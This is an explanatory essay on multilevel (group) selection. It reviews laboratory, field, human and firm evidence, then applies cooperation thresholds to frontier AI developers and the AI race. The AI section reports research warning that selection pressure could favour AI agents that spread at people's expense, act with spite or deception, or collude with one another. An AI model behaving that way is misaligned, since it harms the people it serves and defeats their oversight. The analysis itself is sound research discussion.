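| Groups per line (m) | 48 | 4 |
| Founders per group | 16 | About 44 |
| Source of each new group | One parent group | A mixture of two |
| Rounds of selection | 9 | 6 |
| Response | Large, in both directions | None detected |

Wade's beetles met all three of Leigh's conditions: the groups exchanged no migrants, each group came from a single parent group, and there were more groups than founders per group. The killifish experiment had fewer groups than founders per group, and its groups came from more than one parent group. Once the fish from two tanks had been mixed, the four new tanks differed genetically only by chance, so there was little genetic variation between tanks for selection to act on in the next round.

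The contrast fits the theory but doesn't test it cleanly, because the two experiments also used different species. Baer and colleagues suspected that this difference mattered most. Beetle larvae eat eggs, and genetic differences in cannibalism account for much of the beetles' response. The fish may have no comparable behaviour. Their numbers also tended to swing from one census to the next, perhaps because of when the females gave birth, and these swings would hide an inherited difference.

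Weak selection does not explain the failure. The surviving tanks differed from their line's average by 12 to 16% per round, yet after six rounds the high and low lines differed by only about 11%, which was not statistically significant. Simulations ruled out a group heritability of 0.4 or more, meaning that less than 40% of the selected difference reappeared in the next round, but a smaller response could have gone undetected.

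Wade and David McCauley came closer to a test of group size in 1980, when they varied the number of beetles founding each population. According to Baer and colleagues, selection for larger populations worked with 6 or 12 founders but not with 24 or 48. Levin and Kilmer's simulations had a similar limit of about 25 breeding members, but this is probably a coincidence, since the simulated groups exchanged migrants and lasted much longer. Selection for smaller populations worked even with 24 or 48 founders, but inbreeding reduces population size in these beetles anyway, so this result is weaker evidence about group selection.

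Group selection usually produces a response in the laboratory, but not always. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, lists a dozen laboratory studies and reports a significant response in every one, but leaves out the killifish study. Later experiments on parasitic nematodes also gave mixed results, with a response in only one of three experiments after four rounds of selection on five lines per treatment.

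### Hens, plants and soil

William Muir's experiment with laying hens, published in 1996, is the best-known use of group selection in farming. Hens kept in shared cages peck and sometimes kill one another, so a hen's egg production depends on its cage mates. Muir housed families together, about nine hens to a cage, and selected or rejected each cage as a whole. Within a few generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 9% and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237, as Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) report in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*.

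In *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, published by Prosocial World, David Sloan Wilson describes a second method, in which Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage. Wilson says egg production fell because the most productive hens were those that most suppressed their neighbours. However, Muir's 1996 paper compared the cage-selected line with unselected hens housed singly, so it is much better evidence for the gain from selecting cages than for the contrast with selecting the best hen.

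Some biologists attribute the result to kin selection, since the cage mates were siblings. Wilson replies that both methods used siblings, so kinship cannot explain why their effects differed. This is fair, but kinship still affects the size of the response. In cages of nine unrelated hens, about a ninth of the genetic variance in a trait with additive effects lies between cages. With full siblings the share is five ninths, so selection between cages has five times as much variance to act on.

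Goodnight found in 1985 that thale cress also responds to selection on whole groups. Each treatment had nine groups of 16 plants. Depending on the treatment, Goodnight kept the three groups with the largest average leaf area, the three with the smallest, or three picked at random. Each surviving group founded three new ones. Within each group, Goodnight also chose eight of the 16 plants as parents, again for large leaves, for small leaves or at random. Combining the three options at each level gave nine treatments, including some in which selection on groups and selection on plants favored opposite leaf sizes.

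Selecting individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves, and selecting individual beetles for a tendency to emigrate produced lines that emigrated less. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) links such reversals to interactions among individuals. For example, a plant may have large leaves because it shades its neighbours, and its offspring, grown as a group, would then shade one another.

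Goodnight later used communities of two beetle species to test the role of interactions. Selection on whole communities changed both population size and emigration rate, but the changes disappeared when he separated the species. Adding an unselected strain of the missing species restored the change in emigration rate but not in population size. The response in population size therefore depended on the particular pairing of the two selected strains, a pairing that selection on individuals of either species could not have favoured directly.

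In the usual models, a group's performance depends on its share of cooperators, so large random groups should hardly differ. Wilson and William Swenson started with pots that had each received six grams of the same thoroughly blended soil, then selected soil from under the largest and smallest plants. Each pot contained many millions of microbes, yet the pots diverged visibly within one plant generation, and the selected lines grew plants of different sizes. Small initial differences had grown through interactions among the microbes, which the usual models leave out. Large group size may therefore be less of an obstacle to group selection than the random-group calculation implies, at least for traits of this kind.

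Most of these traits are not altruistic, however. Leaf area and population size have no fixed cost c to a cooperator and no benefit b to its neighbours, so the experiments cannot be compared with a threshold for b/c. They show that groups can inherit differences and respond to selection, which many biologists had doubted. Studies of bacteria have provided better evidence on whether altruism can spread under the same conditions.

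### Bacteria with measured costs and benefits

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, engineered bacteria to act as cooperators or defectors. The cooperators release a signal that switches on antibiotic resistance in all the cells around them, but making the signal slows their own growth. The defectors respond to the signal but don't make it. When groups with different starting proportions of the two grew with the antibiotic, the share of cooperators fell in every group but rose in the population as a whole.

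This is the same reversal as in the worked example of two groups of ten, but here the growth rates came from living cells. Heavy dilution between rounds left only a few cells to found each new group, which kept the groups different.

The cooperators' overall gain also depended on timing. The signal made cooperative groups grow faster but did not raise the number of cells that the medium could support. Once slower groups had caught up, all groups contributed about equally to the total number of cells, and the gain disappeared.

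De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013), in *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, studied a longer-lasting benefit, a lubricant that cells of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* secrete and that lets them swarm across a soft surface. Defectors secrete none but can travel on what others secrete. In 24 hours, a colony of cooperators reached the edge of a dish nine centimetres wide, while a colony of defectors remained less than one centimetre across.

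The researchers used a strain engineered to secrete continuously, at a level set by the amount of a sugar in the medium. They chose the level that produced the largest colonies. They mixed cooperators and defectors in different proportions, started each colony with about a million cells and counted both types a day later. The proportion of cooperators fell in every mixed colony. Colonies that started with a higher proportion of cooperators grew larger, but the gain levelled off once that proportion reached half.

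From these measurements the researchers calculated what would happen if many colonies grew separately and then pooled their cells. They varied relatedness, which here measures how strongly the two types are separated into different colonies, like F_ST. The results were:

- If half of all cells are cooperators, their share rises only when relatedness exceeds 0.53.
- At intermediate levels of relatedness, the two types coexist.
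- Cooperators take over completely only when relatedness exceeds 0.84.

Cooperators need such demanding conditions to take over completely because cooperation has diminishing returns. Once their proportion exceeds one half, another cooperator adds little to the size of the colony, but cooperating still lowers its own fitness by the same amount.

If cells settled at random, a relatedness of 0.84 would require an average of 0.65 cells per site. About half the sites would then receive no cells, and around 70% of the colonies would start from a single cell. De Vargas Roditi and colleagues consider this unlikely where strains mix in nature.

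Their experiment is the most direct test of a threshold among these, although no colonies competed with each other. The researchers checked the calculation by resampling their data, for instance by combining colonies that had started with 17% and 83% cooperators, and the results agreed with the model. The calculation averages over a distribution of colonies, so it tests the variance condition, not the effect of a small number of groups.

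The natural strain does much better because it secretes the lubricant only when it has carbon to spare. In mixed colonies it had a slight advantage over defectors, and the calculation predicted that selection would favour it at every level of relatedness. This kind of cooperation does not have to meet the threshold because it does not reduce the cooperator's fitness. The engineered strain is therefore more useful for testing the theory than for explaining how swarming persists in nature.

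In simulated 48-hour competitions, swarming could still take over at high relatedness because it gives a colony access to more food. A trait that only sped up growth, like the signal in the 2009 experiment, lost at every level of relatedness.

### Why an experimenter's selection is so strong

An experimenter who ranks groups and discards the worst removes most of the luck from group reproduction. In Goodnight's plant experiment, the top three of nine groups each founded three new groups and the other six founded none, however small the difference between third and fourth place. By contrast, in the earlier example of one better group among five, a 10% advantage barely raised that group's chance of producing the next copy.

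Experimenters also replace groups quickly. Wade founded new populations from existing ones every 37 days, which left little time for selection within them. But more frequent selection between groups is not always more effective. In an experiment that Wade and Goodnight published in 1991, beetles responded more strongly to selection every second generation than to selection every generation or every third.

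How new groups form also matters. Goodnight notes that early models mostly mixed the survivors before forming new groups, whereas Wade kept each group's descendants together, so differences between groups could build up over many rounds. The killifish experiment was closer to the early models, and its result was closer to their predictions.

Wilson rejects the charge that these experiments are artificial. He argues that the groups form much as they might in nature, and that a critic who dislikes one set of conditions should run the experiment with another. This answers the objection to how the groups form, but not the one to the strength of selection. Wild flour beetle populations are not ranked and excluded from reproducing, as they are in the laboratory. The experiments establish that groups can respond to selection, but the size of the response is weak evidence of how fast wild groups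 evolve.

Field biologists cannot choose which groups survive, so they estimate selection statistically. One method, contextual analysis, relates an individual's fitness to its own trait z and to its group's average z̄:

fitness = constant + β₁z + β₂z̄.

The coefficient β₁ measures individual selection and β₂ measures group selection. If group membership makes no difference to fitness, β₂ is zero, even when some groups have more offspring because they happen to contain fitter individuals. In the Price equation, those extra offspring would contribute to the between-group part.

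The two methods also disagree when every group contributes the same number of offspring. The Price equation then gives no selection between groups, while contextual analysis gives group selection equal and opposite to individual selection, because the same individual does worse among strong competitors than among weak ones. The measured strength of group selection in a population therefore depends partly on the method.

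*Experimental studies of group selection* reports that every study it covers, on plants, insects and birds, found group selection, often as strong as individual selection. This is evidence that group selection is not negligible. But such estimates usually describe a single generation, and they do not show whether the differences between groups are inherited or how long they last. Predicting cooperation would require knowing both.

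### Clans and countries

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographers' accounts of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often human groups disappear. The proportion of groups lost per generation ranged from about 2% to 31%. Among the Mae Enga, for example, 5 of 14 clans disappeared in 50 years, or about 18% per 25-year generation. Many members of defeated groups survived and joined other groups. This migration mixes genes between groups, but cultural differences between groups can persist if the newcomers adopt their hosts' customs.

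Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single group-beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by this process. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that 10% of groups disappear per generation, that none of those groups has the trait, and that copies of random surviving groups replace them. The share of groups with the trait then grows by 11% per generation and takes 21 generations, or about 520 years, to rise from 10% to 90%. If 5% of groups disappear per generation, the same rise takes about 1,070 years.

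These times are optimistic because they assume that groups with the trait never disappear. They are consistent with slow changes in customs and institutions but are too long to explain changes within a few decades. The study also assumes that the trait persists within groups, so it estimates the speed of selection between groups without testing whether that selection could overcome selection against the trait within them.

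In 2009, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared the variance between neighbouring countries, measured by F_ST, in genetic data and in answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people about their beliefs and values. F_ST averaged about 0.005 for genes and 0.08 for culture. Under the condition F_ST > c/b, altruism with a genetic basis would need a benefit roughly 200 times its cost, while altruism passed on culturally would need a benefit only about 12 times its cost.

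The comparison makes cultural selection much more plausible than genetic selection between large human groups, but 12 is still a high ratio. It may also be an underestimate, because countries often compete mainly with their neighbours, which introduces Akdeniz and van Veelen's cancellation effect. Survey answers are also an indirect measure of cooperation, since people who express different values may still behave alike when helping requires a sacrifice.

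### Competition between firms

Firms compete, fail and replace one another much faster than clans do. In 2018, Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele examined whether competition between firms makes people more trusting. They reasoned that a firm under pressure from rivals does better if its workers cooperate, so norms of cooperation should be more common where competition is stronger.

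Four kinds of evidence agreed with this prediction:

- In American survey data, people who worked in more competitive industries were more likely to say that most people can be trusted.
- Trust rose in American states where competition increased after they deregulated banking.
- German workers who moved to more competitive industries became more trusting.
- In a laboratory game, participants became more trusting when their group had to compete with another.

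The comparison between industries is the weakest of the four, because trusting people may choose different jobs from less trusting people. Following the same workers over time removes much of this problem, but changing jobs alters many things besides competition. The deregulation evidence is useful because individual workers did not choose the change. The laboratory game is the only one of the four in which the researchers assigned competition.

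Even so, the results do not show that cooperative firms replaced uncooperative ones. Workers may have learned that cooperation pays, or managers may have encouraged it once rivals appeared. In the laboratory, people can react to competition within minutes, before any group has replaced another. Laboratory groups also contributed heavily to a shared fund when the lowest-earning groups had to leave the game, perhaps partly because members anticipated elimination.

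The study does not estimate b/c, and trust is not the same as helping others at a cost to oneself. It also cannot separate the effect of the number of firms from that of the intensity of competition, because more competitive industries usually have more firms. Testing b/c > 1 + n/m would require measuring the cost and benefit in populations that differ only in their number of groups.

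## 2023 to 2026: what a handful of frontier AI developers implies

A few firms build the most capable AI systems, and they compete intensely. Cooperation depends on the number and size of competing groups, so the same conditions may apply to this industry. Since 2023, several authors have applied multilevel selection to AI, but they write about AI agents, rules inside firms and people who use AI, not about the number of developers. The thresholds for developers below are therefore illustrations of the 2006 rule, not published estimates.

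### Who has applied multilevel selection to AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI because AI agents differ, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. Competition between companies and between armed forces would favour agents that spread at people's expense. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, whatever their intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument.

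Hendrycks expects group selection to backfire as a way of getting AI agents to cooperate with people. Groups of people and AI agents would have to outcompete groups of AI agents alone, which is unlikely once people add little to a group's performance. Group selection also tends to produce kindness within groups and viciousness between them, as it does among chimpanzees.

This objection fits the donation game, in which only group members share the benefit. It does not establish whether AI agents would cooperate with one another, because Hendrycks gives no group sizes, numbers of groups or costs.

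In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare training a single model to the development of an organism. They compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to natural selection, because these choices determine which models people use, ban or copy. Selecting agents for how well they do relative to others could favour spite and deception, since one agent's loss is then another's gain.

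In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, language models played a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% among Claude agents, fell from about 70% among GPT-4 agents and was often below 60% among Gemini agents. The same selection procedure can therefore give different results with different models. The experiment had no competing groups, so it tested only selection within a population.

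*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the Price equation to firms that employ both people and AI agents. The resulting equation has one term for competition between firms, separate terms for selection among people and among AI agents inside each firm, and further terms linking the two. Harré focuses mainly on how a firm's rules change these terms, for example by punishing repeated defection.

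### A model of people who use AI

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed simulation of group competition. Its groups consist of people who use AI, not of developers or AI agents. Each person learns a skill by imitating the most skilled member of the group. Most fall short of that member's skill, but a few surpass it and raise the skill of later generations. AI reduces the average shortfall but also makes results more alike, so fewer people surpass the person they imitate.

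Some people use AI as a substitute, letting it do most of the work, while others use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but producing the result themselves. Substitute users do better in the short run, so others copy them. Complement users keep more of the variation that lets a group improve, so complement use resembles cooperation. In one comparison, a population adopting substitute use was ahead at first, but one adopting complement use overtook it after 18 generations.

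Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One started without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People could copy how others used AI. They looked only within their own group with probability 0.85 and at the whole population otherwise, so about one encounter in ten was with an outsider. Complement use spread through all three groups, whereas substitute use took over when there were no group boundaries.

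The 0.85 figure comes from a single run. In a test with other settings and 100 runs, complement use won only when the probability was above about 0.9, which leaves fewer than 7% of encounters with outsiders. With weaker boundaries, complement use sometimes rose by chance and then lost to substitute use. Ten groups gave the same result as three, but Zhong and colleagues do not derive a threshold that depends on the number of groups. They also acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical validation.

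The advice to preserve organisational boundaries and a variety of models is a reasonable inference from the simulation. But the simulation is weak evidence for having more frontier developers, because its groups are communities of learners, and many of them could use the same developer's AI.

### How many developers there are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use, so the models that qualify change as AI improves. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), laws define the term by the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York.

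Lists of the leading American developers differ. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* (2026) counts four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, names Meta instead of xAI. Together the two lists contain five developers. Chinese developers would raise the total, but how many count depends on how far behind the best models a developer is allowed to be.

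The number of frontier developers could also change soon. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes the market's structure as unsettled. More companies could catch up if training becomes much cheaper, but only a few very large firms could keep up if each generation of models needs more computing power, data and capital than the last.

There have been too few foundings, mergers and failures to estimate a reliable rate for any of them. The clearest case of a developer splitting is Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 (City AM, *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, 2026). OpenAI survived, so the split added a developer. xAI's merger with the rocket company SpaceX changed its owner but did not remove a frontier developer. Staff also move between developers, as Jan Leike and John Schulman did when they left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024.

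### Three ways to draw the groups

Applying the theory requires first deciding what the groups are. A developer can be treated as a group of staff or of AI agents, and a country as a group of developers.

| | Staff in developers | AI agents in developers | Developers in countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Bearing a personal cost to help colleagues, such as reporting a flaw in one's own work | Spending one's own computing budget on other agents' tasks | Giving costly safety research to domestic rivals |
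| A member reproduces | Colleagues adopt its habits, or the developer hires similar people | The developer runs more copies or trains new agents on its output | New firms copy its methods |
| A member dies | It leaves or changes its habits | The developer withdraws it | It closes |
| A group reproduces | Staff leave to found a similar developer | Another developer copies the whole system of agents | Another country copies the industry |
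| A group dies | The developer closes or a rival absorbs it | The developer closes or replaces the system | The industry collapses |
| Migration | Staff change employers | Models or methods pass between developers | Developers relocate |

None of these cases matches the 2006 model exactly. For example, habits can spread without any change of staff, and a rival can acquire a developer's methods without the developer losing them.

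### Developers as groups of staff

If there are five developers with 2,000 members each, the rule for rare splitting, b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), requires a benefit-to-cost ratio above about 668.

The assumed size is somewhat low. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Five developers of that size would need a ratio of about 1,768.

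Because b is the total benefit to everyone else in the group, a ratio of 668 means that each of the 1,999 colleagues must gain, on average, about a third of the cooperator's cost. If an engineer spends a day documenting a dangerous fault, the documentation would have to save each colleague about a third of a day on average. This is plausible for a fault that threatens the whole company, but not for most everyday help.

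Mergers make the condition harder to meet. The table shows their effect if each developer keeps 2,000 members, and if 10,000 people are spread evenly over the remaining developers.

| Number of developers (m) | b/c must exceed, 2,000 members each | b/c must exceed, 10,000 members in total | Benefit to each colleague, as a share of the cooperator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 501 | 418 | 0.25 |
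| 5 | 668 | 668 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1,001 | 1,251 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2,001 | 3,334 | 1.00 |
| 2 | no ratio is enough | no ratio is enough | no benefit is enough |

Merging five developers into four without job losses nearly doubles the required ratio. The required benefit per colleague, shown in the last column, is almost the same whether or not the merged firm cuts staff, because in large groups it is close to c/(m − 2). The number of developers therefore matters far more than their size for benefits that colleagues need not divide among themselves.

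The result also depends on who counts as a member. If the members are the ten senior managers who make the decisions that matter, and the benefit goes to the other nine, the threshold ratio for five developers is 4.33. If the members are teams, with 50 per developer, the threshold is about 17.7. These figures differ from the first one by a factor of up to 150 for the same companies.

The threshold rises further when people move between developers. If one of five developers disappears every five years and a new one takes its place, a developer lasts 25 years on average. If ten people leave each developer for rivals every year, the number of migrants per group lifetime (z) is 250, and the threshold rises from 668 to about 1,131.

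All these figures assume that one type has taken over each developer before any developer splits. Chance alone would be far too slow. In a group of 2,000, a neutral type that takes over needs about four million replacements to do so, or 2,000 per job. At one replacement per job every four years, that takes about 8,000 years.

A developer could become uniform much faster if it starts small and its founders choose one another. Anthropic's founders came from one company and, as City AM describes it, left to build a rival focused on AI safety and enterprise customers. Such sorting creates larger differences between groups than a random split would. But a developer may lose what made it different if it grows rapidly by hiring thousands of people from the same labour market as its rivals.

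Having few developers with large staffs is also bad for cooperation. Drift would rarely make a large staff uniformly cooperative, and with only five developers, a cooperative group with a 10% advantage would be only slightly more likely to prevail than one with no advantage.

The shadow of lower-level selection adds a problem if a developer does best when only some of its staff make sacrifices for the others. For example, checking colleagues' work has diminishing returns, and a developer whose staff did nothing else would release no products. Even very strong competition between developers would then not raise their average performance above that of a developer where everyone only checks. Managers can avoid this problem by paying specialists to check, because the specialists then sacrifice nothing for the others.

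### Developers as groups of AI agents

A developer can run thousands of agents at once, but many of them may be copies of one model. Five developers with 10,000 independent agents each would need a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 3,334. If each developer's agents come from ten models and selection acts on models, n is 10 and the ratio is 4.33. If all of a developer's agents are copies of a single model, the group has no competing types and the rule does not apply. Copies can still behave differently because of their instructions or what they have learned during a task, so identical models do not guarantee cooperation.

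In some training methods, agents reproduce and die in a fairly literal sense. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes methods that train a population of agents and occasionally replace a weak agent with a copy of a strong one. Some evolutionary algorithms also divide the population into groups, in explicit imitation of group selection.

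The number of developers hardly matters here, because a single developer can set up as many groups as it wants. With a hundred groups of ten agents, cooperation needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 1.10. The developer can also prevent migration and always discard the worst group, as Wade did with beetles. The result would depend on what the developer selects for. Agents that cooperate with one another may not cooperate with people. Hammond and colleagues list collusion, or unwanted cooperation between AI agents, as one of three main ways multi-agent systems can fail.

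Experiments with language models show that group rivalry can affect cooperation even without reproduction. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), two teams of three agents played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one condition, every agent played all the others and tried to get the highest personal score. In another, agents played only the opposing team and tried to win for their own team. A third condition combined the two and produced the most cooperation in two of the three models tested. The other model, Cogito, was especially cooperative with group competition alone, which Tonini and Galke attribute to a poorer understanding of the game.

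No agent or team replaced another in this experiment, so selection did not cause the differences. The instructions may have caused them, since they told agents in each condition what to maximise. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) raises a related problem with such tests. If a prompt states a group target and a number of rounds, an agent can look cooperative merely by dividing the target by the number of rounds.

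Other studies have found conflicting effects of pressure to survive. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites one experiment in which this pressure made debating agents too competitive and worsened their performance, and another in which it led to more cooperative societies. Threatening a group with elimination therefore does not reliably make its agents cooperate.

### Countries as groups of developers

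If the United States and China are the only two groups, m is 2 and the rule never favours cooperation among developers within a country, however large the benefit and however many developers each country has. This result assumes that groups split rarely and die at random. If the less successful country's industry is more likely to collapse, Böttcher and Nagler's formula for selective extinction gives a threshold of 6 for two countries with five developers each.

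The second country also affects cooperation among staff. If developers compete mainly at home, and national industries occasionally replace one another, the rule for groups of groups applies. With two countries, each with five developers of 2,000 members, cooperation then requires a benefit-to-cost ratio of 501. This is lower than the 668 required with one country alone, but about twice the 251 required if all ten developers compete in a single pool.

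But national industries do not replace one another in this way. A country whose developers fall behind can subsidise them, buy foreign models or copy published methods, and it does not become a copy of its rival. This case fits the model worst of the three, so the lack of a solution for two countries is little evidence of whether American or Chinese developers will cooperate at home. Hendrycks's warning is more relevant, because developers that cooperate for their country's sake may compete more fiercely with those abroad.

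### Where the analogy fails

In the 2006 model, a successful group splits and its copy replaces another group, but a successful AI developer mostly grows. Anthropic, for example, overtook OpenAI without replacing it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

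Growth also increases n. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI planned to expand from about 4,500 to 8,000 employees in 2026. If all five developers grew by the same proportion, the threshold would rise from 1,501 to about 2,668. For these developers, growing through success makes the condition harder to meet, whereas in the model a successful group splits and returns to a smaller size. The Price equation can handle unequal growth by giving larger firms more weight, but it provides no threshold in n and m.

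Markets may also reward things other than cooperation among staff. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, but says the lead could be brief because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Neither the choice of customers nor access to capital shows that employees make sacrifices for one another. If competition rewards speed, it may even favour developers whose staff keep quiet about problems that would delay a release.

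The advantage may not last long enough for selection to act on it either. PitchBook (2026), a provider of investment research, estimates that leads on AI benchmarks have a half-life of 6 to 12 months. At a half-life of one year, about 3% of a lead remains after five years. PitchBook considers customers' switching costs more durable, but those protect an established developer whether or not its staff cooperate.

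The most important difference is that managers can change the rules. Harré gives an example that starts from the original Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting always saves a player one year in prison, and adds a penalty that grows with each earlier defection. If the penalty is half a year per earlier defection, a player with three earlier defections faces an extra year and a half, which is more than the year saved by defecting again. Selection within the group then favours cooperation, so cooperation no longer depends on the number of rival groups.

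Such rules have costs because someone has to monitor behaviour and enforce the penalties. Harré assumes that rules whose benefits exceed these costs spread through a large, well-mixed population of firms. With five developers, good rules could easily disappear by chance, or spread because a developer succeeded for other reasons. Developers could correct this by deliberately copying rules that work, if managers can tell which rules caused the success.

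Anthropic deliberately designed its governance structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit, and a trust without a financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors. A company held by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and, with the employees, can overrule the trust. Whether the structure protects safety will depend on how these people use their powers, which no formula in n and m can predict.

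### Why fewer developers may be safer

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, m teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus caution wins, and the probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of caution.

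Teams also differ in how much they mind losing to a rival, which the model calls enmity, e. At e = 0, a rival's safe success is as good as their own, and at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If each team knows only its own capability x, its best choice in equilibrium is

caution = x / (1 + e(m − 1)).

Each extra rival thus leads every team to take fewer precautions. The next table assumes that every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

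| Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

Fewer teams are safer unless enmity is very low. When enmity is below about 0.09, five teams are safer than two, because the best of five is usually more capable and can be more cautious without losing its lead. The percentages depend on the assumed range of capabilities and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, which complicates any call for openness between developers.

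Agreement should also be easier among a few developers, since five form ten pairs that might distrust each other and twenty form 190. But small numbers have not been enough so far. In August 2026, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* found no formal agreement to pause or slow down, though a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release and a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a standards body might have a similar effect. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. That condition is to be expected if a developer that slows down alone loses ground.

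Competition law may prevent such an agreement. A joint slowdown could reduce the pressure to skimp on safety, but it would also limit what competitors sell, and customers cannot easily tell whether developers are being cautious or acting as a cartel. Government rules for every developer would avoid the need for a private agreement, but they would bind foreign developers only if other governments joined in.

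The race model and the 2006 rule give conflicting results about numbers because they concern different kinds of cooperation. Competition between developers rewards the kind in the 2006 rule, where people make sacrifices for their own developer, but punishes the kind in the race model, where developers restrain themselves for everyone's benefit. An engineer who works all weekend so that a model comes out before a rival's is cooperating under the 2006 rule, but helps to speed up the race.

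When considering restraint between developers, the whole industry is a single group and the developers are its members. It has no rival industries to outcompete, so selection between groups cannot favour restraint, however many developers there are. Hendrycks suggests that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competitive struggle on which natural selection depends. Penalties like Harré's could do this between developers as well as within them, if an authority could detect violations and set the penalties higher than what a developer gains by racing ahead.
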